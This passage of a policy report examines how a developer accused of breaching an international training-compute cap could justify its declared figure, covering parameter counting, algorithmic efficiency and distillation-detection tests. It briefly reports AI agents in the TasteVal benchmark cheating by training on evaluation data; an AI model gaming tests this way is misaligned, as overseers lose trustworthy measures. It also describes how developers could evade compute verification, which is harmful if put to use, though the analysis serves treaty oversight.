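| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | 1 trillion | 35 billion | 29 |

The last row comes from Microsoft AI (2026), which developed MAI-Thinking-1. The highest ratio in the table is eight times the lowest, so an honest analyst could easily be wrong by a factor of 2 or 3. If the analysts in the worked example had assumed that one parameter in 10 was active, and the developer showed that it was one in 22, their central estimate would fall by a factor of 2.2, from 4×10^26 to 1.8×10^26 FLOP.

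The bottom of the analysts' range would not necessarily fall as far. If the factor of 3 allowed for a wrong guess about the active share, a documented share would remove that source of error, and the range should narrow as well as fall. A developer that wants to use this explanation should therefore ask the analysts what active share they assumed and how uncertain they were about it.

### How the explanation can backfire

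To correct the analysts' count, the developer has to hand over its own full count, which may include work the analysts could not see. Reinforcement learning is the most likely source of trouble because the model generates many attempts at each problem, and the usual size-based estimate leaves out the compute this takes.

DeepSeek-R1, the company's first well-known reasoning model, has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, so an analyst who estimated compute from model size and the usual token count would give both the same figure. But Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of R1's compute, which would make the total about 25% higher than pretraining alone. Pretraining took 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the calculation above, so R1's total is roughly 4.1×10^24 FLOP.

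AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is a much more extreme case. Choosing one move during self-play took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. An analyst who counted only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the work. Erben and colleagues would count the self-play, because the program generated moves suited to its own current state, which would have had little value for training another model. Language models don't normally search through as many possibilities for each token, so generation should take a smaller share of their compute, but few developers publish that share.

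An estimate based on capability scores alone cannot reliably show how much reinforcement learning a model has had. Different kinds of training produce different gains for the same compute, and reasoning training is the clearest example, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

In the worked example, suppose the declared 6×10^25 FLOP covered only pretraining. If post-training made up 20% of the full total, as it did for R1, that total would be 7.5×10^25. The declaration would be wrong, but the developer would still be under the cap. At 40%, the total would equal the cap. The Commission's rule on discarded samples makes the higher shares more plausible, because a developer that keeps only its model's best attempts must also count the compute used to generate the rest.

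Reused weights cause a similar problem. A developer can start from an existing model, train it further and declare only the new run. If DeepSeek had declared R1 this way, the figure would have been about 8×10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the full total. The Commission's rules require the developer to include the compute used to train the weights it started from. Under those rules, an accused developer that answered "the analysts included our earlier model" would be admitting to an incomplete declaration, though the same answer would be a good explanation under rules that count only the new run.

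A size-based estimate can also miss the compute used to train reused weights. If a developer cut a large model down to a small one and trained it a little more, the analysts would see a small model and assume a small run. Their estimate could then be well below the true total, even though it was high enough to start a dispute.

Merging is the hardest case to agree on. *Assembly of Experts* builds new models, called Chimeras, from the weights of existing ones, so almost all the compute behind a Chimera went into training the original models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single mixture-of-experts model. The total is 10^26 FLOP if all ten count and 10^25 if only the largest does. They suggest counting the largest by default, since combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities, but they acknowledge that a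 developer could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission's rules appear to require the sum. The Frontier Model Forum also includes all the resulting compute if the developer trains the combined model further as a unit. Under a cap of 5×10^25 FLOP, the combined model would be legal if only the largest model counts but illegal if all ten do.

### Which documents settle which dispute

Most disputes about counting depend on a few records. Erben and colleagues list the documents a developer should keep for a regulator. The table matches these, and some more specific records, to the disputes above.

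| Dispute | Record that settles it | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters or only active ones | Architecture specification, with the number of experts each token uses | Lowers the estimate if the analysts assumed too large an active share |
| Number of training tokens | Token counts and text lengths for each phase of training | Replaces a guess, so the estimate can move either way |
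| Chip speed and utilisation | Chip type and count, number format, running time and measured utilisation | Tests the declared figure against the hardware |
| Reinforcement learning and private synthetic data | Diagram of how data moved between phases, with counts of all generated tokens, including rejected ones | Raises the declared figure if the developer left them out |
| Reused or merged weights | Record of the weights the run started from, and the compute total for each earlier model | Raises the declared figure if the developer declared only the new run |
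| Which rules each side used | The full calculation, with a formula for each phase | Shows where the two totals diverge |

The full calculation should come first, because both sides can use it to see which other records they need. If it shows that the developer used the number of active parameters and the analysts guessed it, an architecture specification may be enough. The specification is short and the developer will almost certainly have one, so a state could supply it within the chemical convention's 10 days. Counts of rejected samples will probably be harder to find, since a developer has little reason to keep data it decided not to use. The agreement would need to require these counts in advance.

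The specification is also commercially sensitive. Outsiders could learn a competitor's chip count from satellite images or a cloud company, but active parameters and token counts reveal how a developer designs and trains its models. For this reason Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation. They would accept cluster-wide averages, because at 100,000 chips the hardware fails about every half hour and logs for each chip would be unmanageable. In a counting dispute, however, chip logs don't show what each operation was for. If the developer ran exploratory research on the same chips as the final training run, the logs would give only an upper limit on the run's compute, and the developer would need separate job records to subtract the research.

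The strongest check combines the two formulas. The total calculated from active parameters and tokens should match the total calculated from chips and hours at a plausible utilisation. In the worked example, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would need about 17 days to do the declared 6×10^25 FLOP and about 117 days to do the 4×10^26 that the analysts estimated. A developer that claimed the smaller figure but reported four months of training would need to explain the discrepancy.

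A dishonest developer could understate its tokens and chip-hours by the same factor, and the totals would still match. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the methods can't detect this fraud, so the reported chip-hours need separate proof.

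## Explanation two: more efficient algorithms

Even if a developer and its accusers agree on every counting rule, their compute figures can differ widely, because the developer may have needed less compute than the analysts thought possible. Suppose the analysts in the worked example based their estimate of 4×10^26 FLOP on capability scores. That figure is the compute that the developers of the reference models would have needed to produce an equally capable model. The accused developer says it needed only 6×10^25 FLOP, which would make its methods 6.7 times as efficient as theirs.

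The developer gets no credit for techniques that the reference models already used, however much those techniques improved on older practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much the baseline matters. In a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, the efficiency advantage over the LSTM, the network design that preceded today's transformers, grows by about 63% a year, but the advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. If the analysts also corrected their estimate for the age of the reference models, they have already allowed for average progress, and the developer has to show that it was ahead of the average.

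### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers measure an efficiency gain by comparing how much compute two training methods need to reach the same result. If the old method needs C and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results for language models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, and the data end before reasoning models appeared.

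Ho, the lead author, has since criticised the estimate himself. The model wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, and a critic's correction suggests the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Simpler approaches, which draw a line through the models that reach a given score with the least compute, can also overestimate the rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extending that single comparison over a year would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, annually.

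Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one thing at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known innovations of the period and found that together they improved efficiency less than tenfold. They could explain most of the much larger historical gain only by assuming that some innovations help more as runs get bigger. Extrapolating on that assumption, they estimated that efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year.

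The newest measurement comes from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of them using up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, better recipes cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, and better data cut it by a factor of 12. Together, they cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year. Patel and Han tested their models on fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and they expect the figure would be higher if it included gains that appear only in large runs or on harder tests.

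### How many months the gap represents

If a method improves steadily by a factor of r each year, a g-fold gain takes 12 × log(g) / log(r) months. The table gives this time for the whole 6.7-fold gap and for the 2.2-fold gain that would bring the declared figure to the edge of the analysts' error range.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Months for 6.7 | Months for 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 22 | 9 |
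| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 31 | 13 |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025, small runs | 1.57 | 51 | 21 |
| Ho's best guess in February 2026 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | 16 to 60 | 6 to 8 | 2 to 3 |

The months measure how far the accused developer's methods are ahead of those used for the reference models. If the reference models were a year old, the analysts had not corrected for their age, and algorithms had improved at the historical rate, the developer would have to be about 10 months ahead of its field to explain the whole gap. The field's progress over that year would explain a factor of 2.2 even if the developer had no lead.

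The estimates disagree so widely partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han held compute at a small, fixed amount and looked only at pretraining. Ho's figure includes post-training and the largest runs, so it fits a dispute over a 10^26 cap better, but it is a guess. A commenter on MIRI's estimate objected that it depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. Later models could match them with much less compute without being unusually efficient. An accused developer should check whether the analysts used such models as references, because they would inflate the forensic estimate too.

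A factor of 2.2 is ordinary at most of these rates, and a council could reasonably accept it on fairly light evidence. A factor of 6.7 would be remarkable at the historical rate but only good at Ho's. However, a trend can't show what a particular developer did, and this one may be changing.

### Is AI speeding up the trend?

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better training methods. If they have made that research much faster, historical rates of improvement are too low to describe current progress, and an accused developer's claim of a large recent gain becomes more believable.

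*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended research problems, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts with 2.3 times less experimental compute, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. That advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

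The quality of the final results, ignoring the compute used to produce them, has improved at the same pace since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months. The test problems give quick feedback, whereas a question about a run of 10^26 FLOP may take months to answer. So the study supports the idea that laboratories get more out of each experiment, but it doesn't measure how much less compute they need to train a model as a result.

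Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Both accounts could be true if AI has only kept progress steady as improvements became harder to find. The October report deserves more weight because it included figures, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression in an interview.

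Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. People are writing more software, but this too is weak evidence about training efficiency.

On this evidence, research has probably sped up somewhat, but nobody has shown a speedup large enough to make a sudden 6.7-fold gain routine. Still, a council shouldn't treat the historical rate as a ceiling, especially for a developer whose unreleased models are better than the public ones. The council would be safer asking which methods produced the gain and testing them.

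### A list of named methods

The developer can start with a list of every method that it used and the reference models did not, with the gain it claims for each. "We have better algorithms" is impossible to check, but "we replaced optimizer A with optimizer B and saved 20%" is something other people can try. (An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of text into small changes to the parameters.)

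The NanoGPT speed-run, a public competition that began in May 2024, shows what such a list can look like. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 chips as fast as they can, and they document every record so that others can rerun it. The record started at 45 minutes. In 2026 it fell from 67.56 seconds to 39.9 and then to 6.7. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists dozens of records since January 2025 with the time each one saved. For example, halving a limit on the model's output scores saved 4.8%, and removing one component of the first layer saved 0.5%.

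The speed-run also shows what can go wrong with a list:

- The record that cut the time to 39.9 seconds combined a new optimizer, a shallower network, less precise arithmetic, a large lookup table and other changes. Nobody can tell from the record alone how much each contributed.
- When the organisers changed how they timed runs and updated a software library, the same entry went from 176 to 180.8 seconds. Many of the listed gains are smaller than that 2.7% difference.
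- Some changes save time without saving arithmetic. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* separates ten machine-learning changes, worth roughly 19 seconds together, from six engineering changes worth 9. Faster software would lower a developer's chip-hours, but it wouldn't explain a gap measured in FLOP.

Engineering accounts for a small share of the improvement over the whole competition. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used AI tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that savings in arithmetic explained nearly all of the improvement, while everything else accounted for a factor of only about 1.1. He estimates the rate of improvement at about 1.6 times a year, close to what Patel and Han measured with a different method.

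A council should be wary of multiplying the gains from a list of methods, because methods overlap. The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested would have given a gain of 21.7 if each had kept its full effect, but together they gave 7.9. Similarly, Patel and Han's gains of 3.7 from recipes and 12 from data multiply to 44, while a gain of 1.57 times a year for six years comes to only 15. If an accused developer listed ten methods that each saved a factor of 1.25, the product would be 9.3, more than enough to explain the gap. But if those methods overlapped as much, on a logarithmic scale, as the ones Gundlach and colleagues tested, the real gain would be about 4.5.

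### Testing the methods in small runs

Neutral experts can check the list by training small models with and without each method. For ten methods, they would need one version with all ten, one with none, and ten that each leave one out. Training each version three times, from different random starting points, would show how much of a difference is due to chance. That makes 36 runs at each model size.

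If the largest size is 10^22 FLOP, the 36 runs at that size take about 200,000 hours of H100 time at 50% utilisation, or a little over eight days on 1,000 chips. They cost about $700,000 at the 2024 rental price of $3.44 an hour that Gundlach quotes. Smaller runs, a tenth and a hundredth of that size, add little time or cost. A state could just about finish a basic test within the chemical convention's 10 days if the experts, chips and code were ready on the first morning. They would not be, so the agreement would more sensibly require the list within 10 days and allow some weeks for the tests.

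The experts also have to tune both sides of the comparison. A training method works only with suitable settings, above all the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Patel and Han adjusted the learning rate for nearly every recipe, because a good recipe with a poor setting can look worse than a bad one. For years researchers thought that a simple optimizer called SGD was much worse than the more elaborate Adam for training transformers. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found very little difference once SGD had the right settings. A developer that tuned its own method carefully and left the old one on default settings would claim a large gain, possibly in good faith.

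AI agents have made careful tuning easier. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* described two weeks in which coding agents made about 10,000 small training runs on a version of the speed-run that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. They used 14,000 chip-hours, and the better agent got the training down to 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 models, the best model closed about 82% of the gap to the human record. Neutral experts could have such agents tune the old methods as well as they can, so that the comparison with the developer's methods is fair. *rTaste* (2026) found that agents can check a new paper's claims under controls for a few dollars each.

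The developer shouldn't know the test data in advance. In TasteVal, the most common form of cheating was training on the data meant for checking progress, which accounted for 33% of invalid submissions. A developer that guessed the panel's tests could tune for them in the same way.

Data needs a different kind of test. Patel and Han's results suggest that much of what developers call better algorithms is better text, and their grid of recipes and collections shows that the two can be tested separately. If the improvement comes from filtering, the developer can give the experts its filter. The experts can then run it on a public scrape of the web and train small models on the filtered and unfiltered text. If the improvement comes from text that the developer licensed or paid people to write, the experts need samples, which the developer's contracts may forbid it to share. If another model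 wrote the text, the explanation overlaps with distillation, and the experts also have to ask about that model's compute.

Post-training gains are harder to test from scratch because reasoning training does little for a tiny model, even when the method is excellent. Experts could instead apply the method to a public model of reasonable size and compare the result with what standard post-training achieves. Ho's survey includes estimated gains of 5 to 30 times for individual post-training innovations, and about 10 times for the first reasoning models on some benchmarks, so one such method could account for the whole gap of 6.7.

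### From a small run to a large one

Even a perfect test at 10^22 FLOP is 6,000 times smaller than the run the developer declared. The most serious technical objection to small-scale replication is that the efficiency gain may grow or shrink between those two scales.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that at 2023 compute budgets, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. An expert who had tested the transformer only in tiny runs would have badly underrated it, so an honest developer with a method whose advantage also grows with scale could fail the test.

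Other methods work only when models are small. Gundlach reports that Keller Jordan, the founder of the speed-run, does not expect some of its innovations to scale, and gains in the speed-run's small track are slightly larger than those in its medium one. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Ho. Careful data selection may be another such method. Patel and Han think it matters more for small models, which have little room to store their training data, than for large ones. Some small-scale methods do work on large models. Muon, an optimizer that began as a speed-run record, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

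Experts can reduce the problem by testing at several sizes and extending the trend. If a method's gain is 1.5 at 10^20 FLOP and 2.0 at 10^22, the gain grows by about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute. Extending that trend to 6×10^25 FLOP gives a gain of 3.4.

That figure has a wide error range because extrapolation magnifies small errors in the measurements. If each of the two measured gains could be off by 10%, the slope could be much steeper or nearly flat, and the extrapolated gain could be anywhere from 2.1 to 5.5. In the worked example, a gain of 2.1 is not quite enough to bring the declared figure to the edge of the analysts' range, while a gain of 5.5 explains nearly the whole gap. The extrapolation also assumes that growth stays regular over almost four more factors of ten, which no one can check without a run of that size. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate about as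 far from their own measurements, and they list the sensitivity of the result among their study's weaknesses.

Bigger tests help a lot. A single run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 23 days on 1,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, and costs about $2 million at the same rental price. Two such runs, one with the full set of methods and one without, would leave less than a factor of 100 to extrapolate. Their combined cost of about $4 million is not much money in a dispute that might otherwise end in a challenge inspection or the loss of treaty rights. The weeks of delay matter more, but they are tolerable once the model is public.

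### Whether the method was in the model

A successful test shows that the method works, but not that the developer used it for the accused model. The developer could have found the method after training, or found it long before and still gone over the cap.

If the developer has released the weights, outsiders can check part of this explanation. Changes to the network's architecture are visible in the files, for example as an unusual layer or an extra set of parameters. But nobody can reliably tell from the weights which optimizer, learning-rate schedule or data filter the developer used. A developer whose gain comes mostly from architecture is therefore in a stronger position than one that relies on better optimization or data, which it can tie to the model only through its training records.

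The better an honest developer's new method is, the more its explanation resembles an excuse. Brunborg's record of October 2026 shows that a true claim can be far off the trend. One method cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a factor of 6, which is more than all the previous records since January 2025 had saved together. At 1.6 times a year, that is nearly four years of progress. The method was also simple to describe. Brunborg used the chips' mostly idle host computers to build a table, from 37 billion tokens of text, of which words usually follow a given phrase. He gave the model the most likely continuations as hints, and it learned how much weight to give them.

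An official who compared that claim with the trend would have rejected it. The speed-run record doesn't need support from the trend, because anyone with eight chips can check it. But its gains may not carry over to larger models. The hints helped a small model with passages it had rarely or never seen, and a large model that has read most of the available text would probably benefit less. It is also unclear how to count the work of looking words up in a table, which takes almost no floating-point arithmetic but clearly adds to what the model can do.

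### The price of showing the recipe

A compute cap makes a developer's training methods more valuable to rivals under the same cap, because they cannot legally respond with a bigger run. If a rival learned the accused developer's methods, a run at the limit of 10^26 FLOP would achieve what would have taken 6.7×10^26 FLOP with the old methods. The government that sent the clarification request may well have such rivals under its jurisdiction, so a truthful answer would help them.

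To protect secrets like these, Daley suggests giving sensitive assessments to a panel that both sides have cleared or trust, which would publish only its conclusions and their error ranges. In a compute dispute, the developer would give the panel its code to test. The council would then learn, for example, that the methods cut compute use by a factor of between 2.1 and 5.5, but the requesting state would not learn what the methods were.

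The panel's members would still remember what they learned. Rivals would like to hire anyone competent to run the tests, so the agreement would need to limit where members could work afterwards and pay them enough to accept those limits. The published result could also leak information. If the panel reported that most of the gain came from the optimizer, every laboratory would know where to look. The panel should therefore publish one combined figure without the breakdown, even though the breakdown would make the figure easier to believe.

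The developer can also limit what it reveals by disclosing only the least valuable methods that together cover a factor of 2.2. Some of its methods will no longer be secret anyway, because rivals may have published similar ideas by the time analysts have studied the released model and a government has sent its questions. But a developer that explains only a factor of 2.2 has not cleared itself, and a suspicious government will ask what the remaining methods are.

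Proof of a large gain would also affect the agreement. The parties would have set the cap at 10^26 FLOP because of what models trained with that much compute could do. If one developer can now reach the same abilities with 1.5×10^25, the cap permits models far more capable than the parties intended, and any state that learns the method can build one legally. Daley lists this among the ways a compute limit can go out of date. The council would have a good reason to lower the cap, which gives a developer that has made a real breakthrough another motive to keep quiet about it.

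## Explanation three: distillation, and tests on the accused model

A developer without a better method of its own can match a model trained with more compute by training on another model's output. In the worked example, the developer might say that its model performs like one trained with 4×10^26 FLOP because it learned from a stronger teacher, although its own run took only 6×10^25. Published tests can reliably show that a student trained on a teacher's outputs. But the developer also has to prove that this training made up for the missing compute, which is harder.

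### How a student learns from a teacher

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Today, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the term usually means training a model to predict text collected from a stronger model, typically through its API (the interface that customers' software uses to query it). DeepSeek made its small R1 models this way, by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's written reasoning, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains.

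Distillation takes little compute because the teacher provides a target for every token. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and receive only a single number, its reward. For Alibaba's Qwen3, distillation took 1,800 chip-hours and reinforcement learning took 17,920, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The distilled model also scored higher on a 2024 mathematics competition, 74.4% against 67.6%.

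That comparison concerns a late stage of training, when the student has already been through pretraining. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied students that learned from a teacher during pretraining itself. They add up the cost as follows:

compute ≈ 3 × F_S × D_S + F_T × D_S + 3 × F_T × D_T

F_S and F_T are the numbers of operations the student and the teacher need to process one token, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they are trained on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for running the teacher to produce targets, and the third is for training the teacher.

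If a suitable teacher already exists, a student trained with a modest amount of compute performs better than a model trained normally with the same amount. The advantage disappears with enough compute, though larger students keep it for longer. If the teacher's training is also counted and the teacher has only one student, normal training is always better. Even without counting that training, the compute used to run the teacher can cancel the benefit. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), running the teacher made distillation less compute-efficient than normal training in two of three pairings, although distillation needed less data.

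Busbridge and colleagues used models of up to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens, so by the usual shortcut no student run took more than about 4×10^22 FLOP. The declared run in the worked example is about 1,500 times larger. A council therefore can't assume that distillation during pretraining would have saved much compute at that scale.

The teacher also has to be good enough to account for the accused model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on a rival's outputs among the methods that mainly help a laboratory catch up, and *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people have oversold its importance for Chinese laboratories. If the accused model is clearly better than its declared teacher on all kinds of tasks, distillation is a poor explanation for the difference. This check isn't conclusive, since some of the small students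 in the scaling study predicted text better than their teachers.

A developer can also distill from its own models. Hugging Face reports that most frontier laboratories now use reinforcement learning to train several specialist models and then distill them into one. The final student can seem to have needed little compute because much of the compute went into training the specialists.

### Reasoning transfers better than facts

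Late distillation is much better at teaching a model how to work through a problem than at teaching it new facts. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested the two separately with an artificial task. The facts were 25 tables of random digits, which a model could only memorize. The skill was combining several lookups in a branching order, which requires holding one result while working out another. The student model began knowing 20 of the tables and could combine lookups only in a simple chain. One teacher knew the five missing tables, and another knew how to handle branches.

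They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher would have given at each token. On average across four models, students of the branching teacher solved 79% of problems whose structure was new to them, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the teacher with the extra tables got only 13% of single lookups right.

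The cause was the training objective. The standard objective penalizes a student for writing things the teacher considers unlikely. A student that doesn't know a fact hardly ever writes the right answer, so the objective barely pushes it toward that answer. When Tang and Yang used the opposite objective, which penalizes the student for giving low probability to what the teacher prefers, recall rose from 11% to 54% on one model and from 33% to 94% on another. Results were similar when the student trained on answers written in advance, which is closer to what a customer does with text from an API. So a student can learn facts from a teacher, but the developer has to get the teacher to state them, and teaching broad knowledge of the world this way would take an enormous amount of text.

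The same pattern appeared on real material with the standard objective. A student's score on questions about 2026 fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, although its teacher scored 84.6%. On competition mathematics, a student rose from 17.4% to 23.9% under a teacher that scored 43.8%, closing about a quarter of the gap.

The effect of distillation also depends on when in training it happens. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation into a 1-billion-parameter student at two points. From the start of pretraining, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. After the student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts compared with normal training. By then the student had learned 67% of the facts about which the teacher was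 most certain and only 5% of those about which it was least certain, so the teacher gave weak guidance on most of what remained. Using the teacher only where it was confident raised reasoning scores by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 and kept about 97% of normal factual recall.

This lets analysts check a claim of distillation without the developer's help. If a developer says that it distilled late in training, its model should reason unusually well but know about as many obscure facts as other models of its size and training. Analysts could test the model's factual knowledge with Li's questions, which are used to estimate a model's size. If the model also knows far more than its declared size and token count would suggest, the extra knowledge needs another explanation. The expected result would only weakly support the developer's claim, because heavy reinforcement learning also improves reasoning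 without adding many facts.

### Comparing the model with an earlier version

To detect distillation directly, an analyst can ask whether the accused model finds the teacher's writing unusually predictable. Raw predictability is a poor guide, since some models write text that any other model can predict easily. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with a reference checkpoint, ideally an earlier version of the same model that never trained on the teacher's outputs. They put the same questions to several candidate teachers, then calculate for each answer:

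score = −(ℓ_S − ℓ_R) = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

ℓ_S is the student's average negative log-probability per token of the teacher's answer, and ℓ_R is the same average for the reference checkpoint, an earlier version of the student. A lower ℓ means the model gave the teacher's words higher probability. If ℓ_R is 0.9 and ℓ_S is 0.6, the score is 0.3, and the student gave each token on average about 1.35 times the probability that the reference checkpoint did. The candidate with the highest scores is the most likely teacher.

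To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from four base models, three teachers and two sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. They kept the 19 that distillation had improved. The method picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. Raw predictability without a reference checkpoint picked the right teacher less than a third of the time for students of one teacher, and never for students of the other two. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven models that DeepSeek or other developers had distilled from it.

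Picking a teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether there was any teacher, because some candidate always comes first. To decide whether there was one, the researchers required the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a set margin. A margin chosen using their own students gave the right answer in 85.5% of cases for those students but only 53.6% for the seven outside ones. When they chose the margin using other students of the same teacher, accuracy on the outside models rose to 93%, with no false detections. When the calibration left out the teacher, accuracy on their own students fell to 60.5%, and removing the true teacher from the candidate list led to false detections for 5 of the 19. Experts in a compute dispute should therefore calibrate on other students of the declared teacher, which they could train themselves if nobody else had.

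Rawat and colleagues tested only one arrangement, a single teacher whose text the developer used in the final stage of fine-tuning. They did not test cases where a developer used several teachers or had one model rewrite another's text. The method needs the student's token probabilities, which anyone can calculate from released weights but few online services provide in full. It also depends heavily on the teacher's written reasoning. With only R1's final answers, identification fell to zero. This is a problem for a developer that names a closed model as its teacher, because closed services often show customers only a summary of the reasoning. The reference checkpoint also has to resemble the student. For one teacher, replacing an instruction-tuned reference with its untuned base model cut accuracy from 100% to zero.

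### Comparison models and a p-value

A council might prefer a statement about error rates to a ranking. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, obtain one by building comparison models. From one base model they train 50 students on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same questions. They measure how closely each model tracks the teacher over 500 questions, and do the same for the suspect. The p-value is then:

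p = (1 + number of independent models that track the teacher at least as closely as the suspect) / (1 + number of independent models)

With 50 independent models, the lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Single answers were weak evidence, scoring 0.67 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When the evidence was added up over all the questions, the test caught every distilled suspect and flagged no independent one. It still worked when another model had paraphrased the teacher's text, though less clearly.

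Chen and Du name three limits. The comparison models take a lot of compute to train, the examiner needs questions that were in the suspect's training data, and the suspect must have trained in the same way as the comparison models. The last two are serious obstacles when the suspect denies everything, but a cooperative developer can hand over its questions and training recipe. The comparison models would still take a lot of compute. If the distillation stage in the worked example took 10^23 FLOP, 100 comparison models would take 10^25, a sixth of the declared run. Reaching a p-value of 0.001 would require 999 independent models. In practice, experts would probably have to shrink the comparison and accept a less exact match.

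### Marks placed in advance

A teacher model's owner can also watermark its outputs. A secret key slightly steers the teacher's choice of words, and a student that trains on enough of the text picks up traces of the pattern. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) improves on a scheme in which the key marks a fraction γ of all tokens as "green" at each step. In that scheme, an examiner measures the share g of the student's tokens that are green across n contexts, and the p-value is at most exp(−2n(g − γ)²). If γ is 0.5 and the student chooses green tokens 55% of the time over 1,000 contexts, the p-value is at most 0.007.

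*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) tested a more sensitive detector on 1,200 student models for each setting of the watermark. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, it caught 79% of students in the easiest setting and 45% in the hardest. The best earlier method caught 29% and 1.3%. In the hardest setting, the new detector did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the training text was watermarked.

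The teacher's text must be watermarked when it is written, a requirement that *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) calls a "strong pre-deployment assumption". According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic marks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onwards, so a student that learned from an older Claude model would not carry that mark. A developer that intends to distill its own specialist models could mark their text and give the key to the secretariat before training begins. Otherwise, it could try thousands of keys afterwards until one seemed to fit.

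### When the accused wants a positive result

Researchers built all these tests to detect distillation that a developer denies. In a compute dispute, the accused developer names the teacher model and wants the test to confirm it. A false positive would then help a guilty developer instead of harming an innocent one, and the published error rates come from models whose developers weren't trying to get a positive result.

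Faking a positive result would take very little compute. Rawat and colleagues checked a small student every 16 training examples and found that the true teacher already ranked first after 32. They cut each example off at 2,048 tokens, so those 32 examples contained at most about 65,000 tokens. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on them would take roughly 4×10^16 FLOP, less than a billionth of the declared figure in the worked example. A larger model might need more examples, but the compute would still be trivial. A developer that had gone far over the cap could fine-tune its model on a little teacher text just before release and offer the positive result as its defense.

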